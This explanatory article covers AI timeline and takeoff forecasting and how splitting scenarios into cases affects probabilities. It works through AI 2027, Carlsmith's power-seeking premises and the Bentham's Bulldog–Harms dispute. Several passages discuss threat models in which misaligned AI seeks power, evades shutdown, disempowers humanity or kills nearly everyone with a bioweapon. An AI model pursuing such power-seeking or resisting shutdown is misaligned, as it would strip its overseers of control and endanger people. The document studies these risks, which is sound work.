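# Uncertainty in AI forecasts: how wide distributions over timelines and takeoff speed affect decisions

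## How to read a forecast of when and how fast AI will arrive

AI forecasting estimates when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability and how quickly it will improve after that. Governments, companies and researchers use these estimates to decide which safety problems to take up first, or whether a ten-year project is worth starting. The estimates differ widely. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in early 2025 that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would possibly exist by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, thinks there is an even chance that the full automation of remote work will take until 2045. In Forethought's 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares these views and argues that, because well-informed people disagree this much,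 most people should adopt neither and instead spread their belief over a wide range of years.

An AI timeline is the time until AI reaches a stated milestone. A careful forecaster gives it as a probability distribution over dates, which assigns a probability to each year and one to "never". These probabilities add up to 100%.

### One forecast, read closely

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is one of the best-known people who expect powerful AI soon. In early 2026 he published a probability distribution for the arrival of AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". Ord reports enough figures from it to sketch its cumulative curve, which shows the chance that the milestone has arrived by each date. The survival probability is the chance that it has not yet arrived.

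| Date | Chance of arrival by then | Survival probability |
|---|---|---|
| During 2027 | 10% | 90% |
| January 2029, end of the current US presidential term | 28% | 72% |
| During 2030 | 50% | 50% |
| January 2033, end of the next term | 63% | 37% |
| January 2037, end of the term after that | 76% | 24% |
| Some time after 2050 | 90% | 10% |

The median, or 50th percentile, is the date at which the curve crosses 50%, here 2030. The 10th percentile is the date by which the forecaster sees a 10% chance of arrival, and the 90th percentile is the date by which he sees a 90% chance. The range between those two is the 80% interval. Kokotajlo's ran from 2027 to some point after 2050, and he left a 20% chance that the true date would fall outside it, split evenly between earlier and later.

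The mode is the single most likely year, but its probability can still be low. Kokotajlo's mode was 2028, yet he gave only a 27% chance that the milestone would arrive by then. The mode can also fall well before the median, or middle of the distribution, when the distribution has a right skew, meaning a long tail of late dates. Kokotajlo's 10th percentile was about three years before his median, and his 90th percentile was more than twenty years after it. Most AI timelines have this shape because the milestone can't arrive before today but could be delayed indefinitely. The mean, or average date, is later than the median. Even if each share of probability is placed at the earliest date the table's figures allow, the mean is about 2032. If there is any chance that the milestone never arrives, the mean has no finite value.

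Another weakness of the mode is that it depends on how the calendar is divided. In the same forecast, the most likely single year was 2028, which falls in the current presidential term, but the most likely term was the next one. The next term had 35% of the probability, compared with 28% for the current term, 13% for the term after next and 24% for everything later. Ord points out that planning for the next term alone because it has the largest share would be a mistake, since nearly two thirds of the probability falls outside it.

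Kokotajlo's forecast has since moved earlier. By November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a post he co-wrote, put the chance of reaching this milestone before 2028 at 35% to 65%. The early-2026 figures are useful here as an exercise in reading a forecast, but they are no longer his current view.

### How "AI 2027" became a prediction for 2027

Few people have the patience to read six points on a curve, and the press usually reduces a distribution to a single year. The best-documented case is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). In it, a fictional company automates coding early in 2027 and has superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task, about a year later. Many readers took the title as a statement of when this would happen.

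The scenario in AI 2027 was faster than its authors' medians. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a January 2026 post from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, lists those medians. Kokotajlo's median for AI matching top experts was 2027 when drafting began in January 2024 and 2028 by publication in April 2025. His co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more readable, advised readers at publication, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, to treat it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning faster than about four fifths of the possibilities.

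Lifland explained in *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, that the team kept 2027 because moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a great deal of rewriting, and because everyone on the team still saw 2027 as at or near the most likely year. The year in the title was therefore a mode, as Kokotajlo and colleagues stated in a note they added to the scenario in November 2025.

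In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back" his timeline, and the Guardian ran a similar story. AI Futures Project objected that several such articles had compared its old mode with its new medians. The complaint is fair, though the headlines were right that his forecast had moved later. Kokotajlo's median for AI matching top experts had moved about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030. Starting from the 2027 in the title *AI 2027* makes the shift look a year longer. The group also conceded that it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

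A more general reason to expect a detailed story to predict events too early is that it can leave out delays. The scenario was written one period at a time, and a writer who asks at each step what is most likely to happen next will tend to omit them. Suppose a project has three steps, each with a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking three. The most likely length of each step is one year, which suggests a total of three years. But all three steps take one year only 22% of the time, and the median and most likely totals are both five years. Lifland described a related problem to AXRP. If something drastic has a 3% chance of happening each month, it most likely won't happen in any given month, so a story that always picks the most likely outcome for the month will be too calm. Over two years, the chance of at least one such event is about 52%.

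A date given without a probability is even harder to interpret. Anthropic has predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that it is unclear how likely the company thinks this is, though phrases such as "we expect" suggest more than 50%. Amodei's remark about 2030 is clearer, because "possibly" by one date and "almost certainly" by another at least give two rough points on a cumulative probability curve.

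### Which milestone?

A forecast date means little unless the reader knows which milestone it refers to. When the AXRP host asked why the scenario had superhuman AI in 2027, Lifland first asked which kind of superhuman AI he meant, because the answer depends on the milestone. The usual label, artificial general intelligence (AGI), does not specify a precise milestone. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which hikers can sensibly plan to walk into even though they will not agree on the step at which they entered it.

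Forecasters have responded with narrower definitions. The definition of Automated Coder below follows the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo's date for it comes from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026).

| Milestone | Reached when | A forecast, with its date |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Kokotajlo, August 2026: median November 2027 |
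| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | An AI company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | Kokotajlo, August 2026: 50% before 2029 |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI equals or beats the best human experts in nearly every kind of intellectual work | Kokotajlo, January 2026: median December 2030 |
| Transformative AI | AI could take over the world if misaligned, and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Ord, early 2026: median 2038 |

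The first two milestones concern what happens inside an AI company. TED-AI covers nearly all intellectual work, while Ord's transformative AI is partly a claim about effects on the outside world, which may lag behind what the systems can do. Ord's median of 2038 and Kokotajlo's of 2030 therefore differ both because the two men hold different beliefs and because they are forecasting different events. The medians alone don't show how much of the eight-year gap is disagreement. Ord himself treats the two events as the same when he restates Kokotajlo's TED-AI figures as chances of "transformative AI".

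Which of two people expects AI sooner may depend on the milestone. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* said their forecast was close to Lifland's overall, but earlier for Automated Coder and later for TED-AI.

Forecasts also depend on assumptions. Until August 2026, the AI Futures forecasters had not made clear whether their dates allowed for governments or companies deliberately slowing AI down, and some of them had been assuming that nobody would. They then specified in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates are based on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible. Someone who thinks a deliberate slowdown is likely could accept all of those dates and still expect the milestones later.

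### Arrival and takeoff

A timeline gives the date of a milestone. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI moves from one high level of ability to a much higher one, and it too is meaningless until both levels are defined. The two can vary separately. If AI automates coding in 2028, it might surpass every human expert within months or not until 2040. In the slower case, people would have twelve years to study very capable systems before those systems surpass them.

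Kokotajlo and Lifland differed on both timelines and takeoff speed at the start of 2026. Kokotajlo's medians were late 2029 for Automated Coder and December 2030 for TED-AI, about a year apart. Lifland's were early 2032 and January 2035, about three years apart. These gaps give only a rough idea of the median takeoff, because medians, unlike means, do not subtract exactly. AI Futures Project records that Lifland placed Automated Coder about a year and a half later than the group's computer model did, but TED-AI about a year and a half earlier, so calling him "more cautious than the model" would be wrong about TED-AI. He thought the model's takeoff was too slow, partly because it left out the automation of hardware research.

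Takeoff receives less attention than timelines, although the group considers it at least as important to forecast.

### What "more uncertain" can mean

People who say that a forecaster ought to be more uncertain may be asking for any of several changes, and these have different consequences.

Widening a distribution, in the strict sense, means moving probability from the middle to both ends while keeping the median fixed. For example, a forecast might have a median of five years and an 80% interval of 2 to 12.5 years. A wider version might keep the five-year median but have an 80% interval of 1 to 25 years. The first year alone now has the 10% chance that the first two years had before, so arrival within two years is more likely, as is a wait of more than 12.5 years.

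Moving the median later is a different operation, though forecasters often do it in the name of humility. Shifting the whole distribution later makes arrival within two years less likely. Doubt about a model does not justify that shift unless there is reason to think the model's mistakes tend to produce dates that are too early. Lifland has repeatedly set his dates later than his models' output to allow for mistakes in the models, and he had some evidence that the dates were too early. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* he recalled that an earlier model had given December 2028 for a coding milestone where he had said 2030, and judged that 2030 now looked closer.

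In practice, widening a forecast and moving it later are hard to separate. Brendan Halstead, the third author of that update, thought the model's 70% chance of Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035 were too confident, and cut them to 60% and 80%. He also wrote that unknown factors should push the median later, so correcting for overconfidence partly meant moving the forecast later. In reply to a reader, AI Futures Project gave another reason that later forecasts tend to be wider, which is that when timelines lengthen, the uncertainty spreads over more years in the right tail.

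A forecaster can also mix in other people's views. Giving equal weight to a colleague means averaging the two cumulative curves, date by date. Ord suggests that mixing three experts' distributions this way is a reasonable approach. The mixture is often, but not always, wider than the forecaster's original distribution, and the median usually moves as well. In August 2026, according to Lifland and colleagues, Kokotajlo's 80% interval for Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, with a median of November 2027. Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070, with a median of January 2030. An equal mixture has a median between the two. Adopting it would give Kokotajlo a later median and a much longer tail. Lifland would get an earlier median and a shorter tail, because Kokotajlo puts very little probability on the distant decades.

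## What splitting a scenario into cases should do to its probability

Splitting a scenario into cases adds no new information, unlike averaging in a colleague's forecast, so it shouldn't by itself change the scenario's probability. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance and then lists the ways it could happen should still give it 70%, unless writing the list reminded her of something she had overlooked. In experiments on human judgement, people's estimates change anyway, and AI forecasters have argued for years over whether the new estimates are better or worse.

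### The law of total probability

A partition is a division of the possibilities into cases that do not overlap and together cover everything. If the cases C₁ to Cₙ form a partition, the law of total probability gives the chance of any event A:

P(A) = P(C₁) × P(A | C₁) + P(C₂) × P(A | C₂) + … + P(Cₙ) × P(A | Cₙ)

Here P(A | C₁) is the chance that A happens if C₁ is the true case. The total chance of A is the average of these conditional chances, weighted by how likely each case is.

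Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2032. She then decides that whether this happens depends mostly on the supply of computing power, and splits the future into three cases.

| Computing power up to 2032 | Chance of this case | Chance of full automation in this case | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows at the recent pace or faster | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
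| Grows more slowly | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| Stops growing | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.65 |

She now has two different probabilities for the same event, 70% and 65%, so at least one of her seven numbers needs to change, but she can't tell which from the formula. She could lower the total to 65%, raise the conditional probability in the middle case from 60% to 77%, raise the one in the last case from 10% to 35%, or move about six percentage points of weight from the last case to the first. If she changed only the conditional probability in the first case, she would have to raise it to 100%, which she presumably doesn't believe.

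She should revise whichever number has the weakest support. If the 70% was a first impression and she took the weights from data on chip production, she should revise the 70%. But if the 70% came from a model with a decent track record and the 10% was a guess about a case she had hardly considered, she should look again at the 10%. A five-point gap could be noise, but a thirty-point gap would more likely mean that the two estimates were about different things. For example, her 70% may have assumed that there would be no war over Taiwan, while the third case includes one.

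Because the total probability is a weighted average of the conditional probabilities, it must lie between the lowest and the highest of them, here 10% and 90%. Splitting a scenario into many cases therefore can't make an event improbable if it is probable in every case. Once she learns what happened to computing power, her forecast will move to 90%, 60% or 10%, but the average of those three, weighted by her current probabilities, is the 65% she has now. If she expects her forecast to fall on average, she should lower it now.

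### Many paths to one outcome

People often treat a long list of possible paths as a reason for doubt about the destination. Whether it is one depends on how differently the paths end, and the law of total variance makes this exact. Variance measures spread, as the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to interpret because it is in the same units as the forecast. For a quantity Y and a set of cases C:

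Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | C)] + Var(E[Y | C])

The first term is the average variance inside the cases. The second is the variance between the cases' means.

Suppose AI is certain to reach a milestone eventually, so that the date has a mean, and that it could get there by any of three equally likely routes: larger models, a new training method, or big teams of AI agents. If the expected date is 2032 by every route, with a standard deviation of two years, the variance between routes is zero and the overall standard deviation is also two years. Not knowing which route AI will take therefore adds no uncertainty about the date. Now let the routes have mean dates of 2029, 2032 and 2041, each still with a standard deviation of two years. The variance within routes is 4 and the variance between them is 26, for a total of 30, which gives a standard deviation of about five and a half years.

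The split did not create that extra spread. If the forecaster gave a standard deviation of two years before she thought about routes, she was picturing only one of them and was overconfident from the start. If she gave five and a half years, that figure already included the differences between routes, and the distribution for each route should on average be narrower than the overall one. If she kept five and a half years within each route and then added the spread between routes, she would count the same uncertainty twice and get a variance of 56, or a standard deviation of seven and a half years.

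The law also applies to yes-or-no events, where an event of probability p has variance p(1 − p). In the computing-power example, the total variance is 0.2275, of which 0.0925 comes from differences between the cases. Learning what happened to computing power would therefore remove, on average, about two fifths of the forecaster's uncertainty about automation.

The scenario *AI 2027* involves both sorts of split. Its co-author Eli Lifland told AXRP that the team had forced itself to choose one specific set of goals for the fictional AIs, although it gave that choice only perhaps 10% or 20%. The scenario also has the AIs kill nearly everyone with a bioweapon. Lifland considers that result "overdetermined" once misaligned AIs are running everything, because they would have many other means. Showing that the bioweapon is implausible would therefore barely change the probability of the outcome.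 But Lifland's claim assumes that misaligned AIs already run everything, and whether that happens is much less certain. The team also wrote two endings with different outcomes, which diverge when the leading company decides whether to slow down.

### Chains of required steps

Another way to break up a scenario is into steps that must all happen. An argument of this form is conjunctive: its conclusion needs every one of its claims to be true. The chance that all the steps happen is

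P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁ and … and Aₙ₋₁)

A scenario that requires five steps has a 33% probability if each step has an 80% chance, given the steps before it, and a 59% probability if each has a 90% chance. Choosing 90% over 80% nearly doubles the result, but few people could say which figure is right for a one-off political or technical development.

In a disjunctive argument, by contrast, any one of several claims is enough to establish the conclusion. Every conjunctive argument for an outcome is also a disjunctive argument against it. If each of the five steps has a 20% chance of failing, and any failure prevents the outcome, there is a 67% chance that the outcome is prevented.

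Most mistakes in applying this formula involve the conditions after the vertical bars. Suppose a forecaster judges each of five steps separately, without assuming that the earlier ones have happened, and gives each an 80% chance. Those figures alone allow the chance of all five to be anywhere from 0% to 80%. It is 80% if the steps always succeed or fail together, 33% if they are independent, and 0% if every possible outcome has exactly one failed step. A forecaster who multiplies the five figures is assuming independence, perhaps without noticing.

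The product is also only the chance of that chain. If the outcome could come about in another way, the forecaster has to add the chance of that. Until then, the product is a lower bound on the outcome's probability, even if every number in it is right.

### The multiple stage fallacy

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a Facebook post from early 2016, Eliezer Yudkowsky named the misuse of such chains. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. His example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to get through and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to about 1.6%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance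 of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave Trump a 74% chance of winning the nomination.

Of the three errors Yudkowsky blames, the main one is a failure to condition on earlier steps. He suspects Silver imagined the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates the next spring, when he should have imagined a Trump who had already won four times. Even people who know the rule find this hard, because a hypothetical surprise changes their minds less than a real one does. Another error is giving middling probabilities. People hesitate to say 98%, so anyone who lists enough stages can make the chance of nearly anything seem close to zero, and a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more. If an event with a true probability of 90% is split into ten equally likely steps, each step needs a conditional probability of about 99%. Someone who cautiously gives each step 95% ends up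 with about 60% for the event. Yudkowsky thinks readers who have studied overconfidence are especially prone to this mistake.

The remaining error is to overlook alternative routes and so treat a step as necessary when it isn't. Yudkowsky did not think this had mattered much in Silver's case. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later and more cautious account, does give an example from that case. Silver's sixth stage was a fight at the party convention, but Trump won enough delegates beforehand that there was no fight.

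The example is weaker evidence against Silver than it looks. Market prices reflected how convincingly Trump had won the early contests, as well as the fact that he had passed four stages, so part of the gap between 25% and 74% came from new information. Correcting the last two stages would also still have left his nomination a long shot. With 50% at each of the first four stages and 74% for the last two together, the forecast rises from 1.6% to 4.6%. Arbital accepts that a low starting probability might have been reasonable.

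Yudkowsky's other target was Jeff Kaufman, a blogger who had multiplied around thirty probabilities to estimate whether cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later, would work. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post explained how the conditioning in that estimate might go wrong. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did, a likely explanation would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make it more likely that somebody would develop the technology for revival. In a reply that March, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) accepted that the three errors can make a model go wrong. Two other commenters could not find them in his estimate.

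Several people also objected to the name, because the product rule is a theorem and using it can't be a fallacy. Critics can also use the label to dismiss a calculation for having many stages without showing which number is wrong. One commenter recalled that the top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, routinely broke questions into steps. This is only one person's recollection, but Yudkowsky's advice never to reason this way is based on little more than the Silver case and his own experience. The three errors he describes make a good checklist, but they don't justify never using the method.

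### Carlsmith's six premises

The chain that AI safety researchers have argued over most is Joe Carlsmith's. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power would permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He gave six premises, each conditional on the ones before. Nate Soares of MIRI replied with his own figures for the same premises in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

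| Premise, given the earlier ones | Carlsmith, 2021 | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Building highly capable AI agents that plan, and understand what power would gain them, becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 90% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
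| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| All six | 5% | 69% |

In a May 2022 note, Carlsmith raised his estimate to above 10% without giving new figures for the premises. Modest changes would be enough to produce that increase, such as raising both of the 40% figures to 57%. He had warned from the beginning that the number was unstable. His central estimate ranged from 1% to 10% depending on his mood, and when he tried low and high values for every premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

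Carlsmith knew of Yudkowsky's criticism and conceded much of it in advance. He accepted that people may fail to update on earlier premises and that the number of premises may affect the result. He also accepted that the conclusion could be true even if a premise were false, since someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident or build one out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive. He therefore called the 5% a lower bound and thought another percentage point or two would cover such cases. But he also argued that using very few premises, or guessing the conclusion directly, can hide how many things have to happen. Some outcomes do have many requirements, and a bias in one method doesn't make another method better.

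Soares feared that Carlsmith's 5% estimate was mostly a product of its format. He argued that if a writer tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps, every step ends up near 50% and the answer near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. That is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's estimate is between the two.

Carlsmith's appendix allows a partial test of whether the number of premises determined his answer. It compresses the argument from six premises to three, with chances of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. If the number of premises had mattered that much, the result should have risen about eightfold, but it stayed close to the longer version's 5.1%. It should have been slightly higher than 5.1%, since the short version also covers worlds without strong incentives, but half a percentage point is well within the noise in his estimates. The test is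 weak, though, because Carlsmith had grown used to the six premises and tried to keep his numbers consistent.

Soares ran the same comparison on himself. He gave the three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He predicted that the six-premise version would come out lower, filled it in quickly, and got 69%. The effect lowered his estimate by eight points even though he was watching for it, but one set of quick estimates is weak evidence.

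Soares's other objection was that Carlsmith had made catastrophe the outcome that requires every condition to hold. Carlsmith had tried to offset framing effects by restating the argument as a list of ways for things to turn out fine. But that version is disjunctive, Soares pointed out, so middling probabilities still raise the estimate for survival and lower the one for catastrophe. He suggested a conjunctive argument for survival instead, in which humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research culture. Someone trying to be modest might assign these 50%, 75% and 60%, and conclude that the chance of survival is 22.5%.

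Carlsmith answered that people might survive without all three. He is right, and catastrophe could likewise happen without every item on his own list. Multiplying the probabilities in each list therefore gives only a lower bound, on catastrophe for his list and on survival for the other. Someone who accepted both sets of numbers could put the chance of catastrophe anywhere from 5% to 77.5%, and would need to examine the routes that neither list covers to narrow that range.

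Carlsmith and Soares ended up closer on method than on their overall estimates. Carlsmith holds that some claims are conjunctive by nature and should be broken into parts, such as the prediction that a shark will eat you while lightning strikes you, shortly after you win the lottery. Soares agreed that some arguments are like this. When a hidden cause links several steps, Carlsmith would make it a separate premise. For Silver's forecast, he suggested asking directly whether Trump was a very effective campaigner.

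As an example with invented numbers, suppose that in 2015 a forecaster gives a 10% chance that Trump is a very effective campaigner, with a 90% chance of passing each of six stages, and a 90% chance that he isn't, with a 40% chance of passing each one. The average chance of passing a stage is 45%, and multiplying six of those gives 0.8%. Calculating the chance of passing all six stages separately for each case, then weighting each result by the probability of that case and adding them, gives 5.7%. After four wins, the chance that Trump is an effective campaigner has risen from 10% to 74%, and the chance that he passes both remaining stages is 64%. A forecaster can therefore start with a low probability and end with a high one without having made a mistake at either time.

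Splitting the scenario into premises shows where Soares and Carlsmith disagree. Soares's total is about thirteen times Carlsmith's, and two premises account for a factor of more than five. One concerns how hard it is to build safe systems, and the other concerns whether a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into total disempowerment. On the second, Soares argued that few systems could do a trillion dollars of damage but be unable to kill everyone. Carlsmith replied that he had been thinking of revising that premise because the two outcomes may be more correlated than he had assumed.

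### Bentham's Bulldog and the five safeguards

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that building superintelligence would kill everyone. In a review of the book, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog put the chance that misaligned AI will kill or permanently disempower everyone at 2.6%. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, criticized the estimate in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, saying the blogger had made all three of the errors Yudkowsky identified.

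The Bulldog's chain has five safeguards, each of which might prevent disaster if the earlier ones fail. He estimates a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents, 70% that ordinary training makes them safe, 70% that better alignment methods work if ordinary training does not, 60% that people catch a dangerous system and shut it down, and 20% that AI is unable to defeat humanity even then. Disaster requires all five to fail, so its probability is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. He denies committing the multiple stage fallacy because he explicitly conditioned each figure on the failure of the earlier safeguards. He adds that people can also err in the other direction by forgetting to multiply at all.

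Harms replied that a forecaster can claim to have conditioned without doing so. The Bulldog had written of taking "the outside view on each step", which means judging a step by general experience with similar things. Harms compared this to estimating humanity's chance of surviving superintelligence for a century by going year by year. A 99% chance of survival might sound fair for a distant year such as 2093, but a hundred such years imply a 63% chance of extinction. People who had lived alongside superintelligence until 2093 would know a great deal about how dangerous it was, and using 99% for every year ignores that knowledge. The long chain exaggerates the danger in this example, so the error does not always favour optimism.

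Conditioning properly could change the Bulldog's result a lot. If ordinary training fails, a likely reason is that alignment is hard, which would also make better methods less likely to work. Moderately lowering the probability that better methods work, from 70% to 40%, and the probability of a timely shutdown, from 60% to 40%, triples the total to 7.8%.

Harms's list of omitted routes includes people using an obedient superintelligence to commit mass murder, which the Bulldog had considered separately and given 8%. Its omission matters to anyone who takes 2.6% as the whole risk from AI, but it is not an error in an estimate of misalignment risk. Two other omissions are harder for the Bulldog to justify. A single rogue system might do irreparable harm even if nearly all the others were safe, and people might lose control gradually, with no moment of takeover.

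Harms was most scornful of the 60% chance of a timely shutdown. He said the AI would have to be strong enough to count as superintelligent but weak enough for people to catch it. Several other things would also have to go right, and he quoted the Bulldog's own remark that five steps at 80% each come to only about one in three. Harms had criticised this kind of multiplication, but his use of it here was fair, because a shutdown requires a series of steps that the single figure of 60% leaves out. There is also some risk of double counting, because the Bulldog's first safeguard already included the possibility of a global ban.

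Harms concluded that anyone who gives less than a 5% chance of doom, if superintelligence is built, is overconfident or uninformed. The Bulldog's figure on the same condition is 2.9%. Harms himself is far more pessimistic than 5%, but the lowest estimate he considers reasonable is less than twice the one he set out to refute. Lowering both of the Bulldog's 70% figures to 60% would raise the 2.9% to about 5%.

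### A procedure for splitting a forecast

A forecaster who wants the benefits of splitting without the errors can work in this order.

1. Write down the unsplit estimate first, with its date and assumptions. It is only useful as a check if the split hasn't already influenced it.
2. List the cases and make sure that no two can be true together. If a global ban would count under two headings, choose one.
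3. Check that the list is complete, and add a remainder for everything not on it. The remainder needs its own probability and its own conditional chance of the outcome. In the computing-power example, giving 10% to unlisted cases and shrinking the others in proportion would put the total somewhere between 58.5% and 68.5%, depending on how likely automation is in the remainder. The remainder can also be too big. Kaufman removed most of his from a later cryonics model, after long discussion had persuaded him that his list covered nearly everything.
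4. Take chains of steps in order. At each one, suppose that the earlier steps have happened and ask what would best explain them. If one cause would explain several steps, make it a case of its own and follow the chain separately with and without it. Be willing to write 97% where the earlier steps justify it.
5. Add up the cases and compare the total with the unsplit estimate. If they differ, first check that both refer to the same event, then revise the number with the least evidence behind it.

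Building a second chain towards the opposite outcome is worthwhile when a question is contested. If the products of the two chains' step probabilities add up to more than 100%, at least one step probability is too high. If they add up to much less, the missing probability belongs to routes that neither chain includes.

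## How listing cases shifts people's estimates

When people split an event into cases, the total probability they give it usually changes. Psychologists have studied this since the 1970s and find that people give too little probability to cases missing from a list, and that an event seems likelier once its parts are named. Asking forecasters to fill in a complete set of bins may correct ranges that are too narrow, though that result is disputed.

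### Missing cases and named parts

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system could fail into categories. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (*Fault trees*, 1978) showed people a tree of reasons a car might fail to start and asked what share of failures each branch caused. The full tree had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. The 93 people who saw it attributed 7.8% of failures to the seventh branch.

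Another 29 people saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems". Going by the first group's figures, that branch should have risen to 46.8%, but it rose only to 14%. A third group of 26 people saw a tree without the other three named branches. They gave "all other problems" 22.7%, when it should have been 61.1%. Most of the missing probability had gone to the branches still shown, and experienced mechanics made the same mistake.

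A list can also leave out a case and have no remainder category to cover it. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, describe an online calculator that the American mortgage company Freddie Mac provided to help people decide whether to buy a home. The calculator accepted only yearly price changes between 0% and 100%. US house prices then fell from 2007 to early 2010, at one point by 12% a year. Freddie Mac nearly failed in 2008, but its calculator did not accept negative numbers until December 2010.

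Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they drew it as two branches. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain this by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can receive different ones. Each description has some support, s, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is

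P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Listing the cases that make up hypothesis A reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes others more vivid, so the cases together have at least as much support as A had as a whole. A's estimated probability is its share of the total support for A and the alternative, B. If A starts with a support of 2 and B with 3, A gets 40%. If listing A's cases raises its support to 3, A gets 50%. Listing B's cases instead would make A seem less likely.

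Tversky and Koehler tested the theory on 120 Stanford undergraduates. Half of them judged the probability of various causes of death for a person who had recently died in the United States.

| Cause of death | Judged as one category | Sum of three named parts |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 58% | 73% |
| Unnatural | 32% | 53% |

When the parts were listed, people put heart disease at 22%, cancer at 18% and other natural causes at 33%. Accidents alone got 32%, the same as the whole unnatural category when its parts weren't listed, and the six parts add up to 126%. About 92% of deaths were natural, so listing the parts moved the estimate for natural causes closer to the truth and the estimate for unnatural causes further from it. Scaling the six parts down to total 100% puts natural causes back at 58%.

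The other half of the students estimated how many people die from each cause in a year. Their estimates for the parts added up to 20% more than the whole for natural causes and 36% more for unnatural ones, compared with 26% and 66% for the students who judged probabilities. So thinking in frequencies reduces the error but doesn't remove it. Checking that an event and its opposite add up to 100% won't expose the error, because people usually get that sum about right.

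Support theory gives another reason for caution about the lists in the dispute over Joe Carlsmith's argument. His restatement of it as a list of ways for things to turn out fine splits survival into specific cases, which should make survival seem more likely, even to a reader who finds every case obvious. A list of ways for AI to cause a catastrophe should have the opposite effect. Some of that change may be justified, since the people with the short fault trees had overlooked things. But a reader has a reason to revise her estimate only if the list includes something she had not already counted.

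### The pull towards equal shares

The choice of which cases to list can shift people's estimates even when their answers must add up to 100%. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, argue that people start by giving every listed case the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. The result is partition dependence, in which the probability people assign to an event depends on how the question divides up the possibilities. In five studies, they found it for both separate events and numerical quantities. It was weaker among people who knew the subject better, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it. They also concluded that forgetting the unlisted causes could not fully explain the fault-tree results.

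The wording of a question alone can suggest a partition. In experiments from 2003, Fox and Rottenstreich asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the coming week, which suggests two cases, Sunday or not, and a starting point of one half. They asked others for the probability that the hottest day would be Sunday, which suggests seven cases and a starting point of one seventh. The answers leaned towards those starting points. In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated four of the studies from that work with 603 Americans. They again found support for partition dependence, but the effect was more sensitive to context than they had expected.

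A simple model shows what this could do to an AI timeline. Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, treat a judged probability as a mixture of what the person believes and an equal share for every case. In its simplest form, for an event that covers k of the n cases on a list:

judged probability = (1 − w) × belief + w × k/n

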